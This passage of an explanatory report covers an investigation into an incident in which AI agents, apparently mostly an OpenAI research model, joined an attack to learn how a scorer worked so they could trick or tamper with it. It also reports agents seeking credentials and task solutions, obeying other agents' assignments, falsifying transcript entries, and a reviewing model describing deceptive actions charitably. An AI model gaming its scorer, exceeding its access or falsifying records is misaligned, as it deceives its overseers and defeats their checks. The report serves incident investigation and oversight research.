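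Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared infrastructure and credentials. An earlier news report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the goal as stealing test solutions, a natural guess because a break-in to find answers can look much the same from the outside as one to study the scorer. The agents' chains of thought gave investigators evidence to tell the two apart, and revealed the mistaken belief about the scorer.

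The agents cited these reasons, but nobody could test whether removing them would have changed what the agents did. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. If the investigators had had access, they could have given the agents only solvable tasks, or told them truthfully how the scorer worked, to see whether they still joined the attack. They had only the equivalent of the first column of figures about the funding email, showing which motives the model cited.

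At least one other explanation fits the record. Agents on the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated them as instructions. An agent could then have joined mainly because another agent asked it to, and written about learning how the scorer worked because its assignment gave that as the purpose. Rerunning agents without such requests would help separate the two explanations.

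Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, analyse most of the material. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that the action was deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying, but they could not rule this out.

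Other experiments suggest that models readily justify what they are asked to explain. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested three older language models by asking them to explain 20 demonstrably wrong actions by another agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each confidently justified 16 of them, and a Gemini model justified 19. For example, they presented the wrong action as caution about costs. The samples are small and the models are far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates may not carry over. Still, the pattern matches the charitable readings that Wijk and colleagues noticed.

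The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of them. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

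### From stated reasons to training

Even a complete and accurate chain of thought would not explain why training produced an agent that was willing to join the attack. An agent can write that it wants to trick the scorer, but it has no record of the rewards that made such a plan more likely. Training might have rewarded earlier agents for passing scores obtained by cheating, or for persisting with tasks that looked hopeless. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have made them more willing to accept assignments. Any of these could lead an agent to write the same reason, but engineers would have to change a different part of the training in each case to prevent another incident.

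Wijk and colleagues could not pursue these possibilities. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including what the agents did, what reasoning they gave and whether they concealed their actions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. OpenAI also removed from the report some details of how it had trained the research model.

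*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups, based on methods for investigating accidents in other safety-critical fields. System factors come from training and design, contextual factors from the situation in which the agent acts, and cognitive factors from the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the Hugging Face incident, training to collaborate would be a system factor, the impossible tasks were a contextual one, and the false belief about the scorer was a cognitive one. The transcripts provide evidence about the contextual and cognitive factors. To investigate system factors, investigators also need documentation of the system and access to it, and under the framework, developers should keep both available.

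METR had set out its own proposal for such investigations before its staff went to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review the investigation of the most serious incidents, and that it had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An investigation of root causes should establish whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigators would need to be able to:

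- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read the complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview the developer's staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training;
- for the most thorough investigations, retrain models without specific parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.
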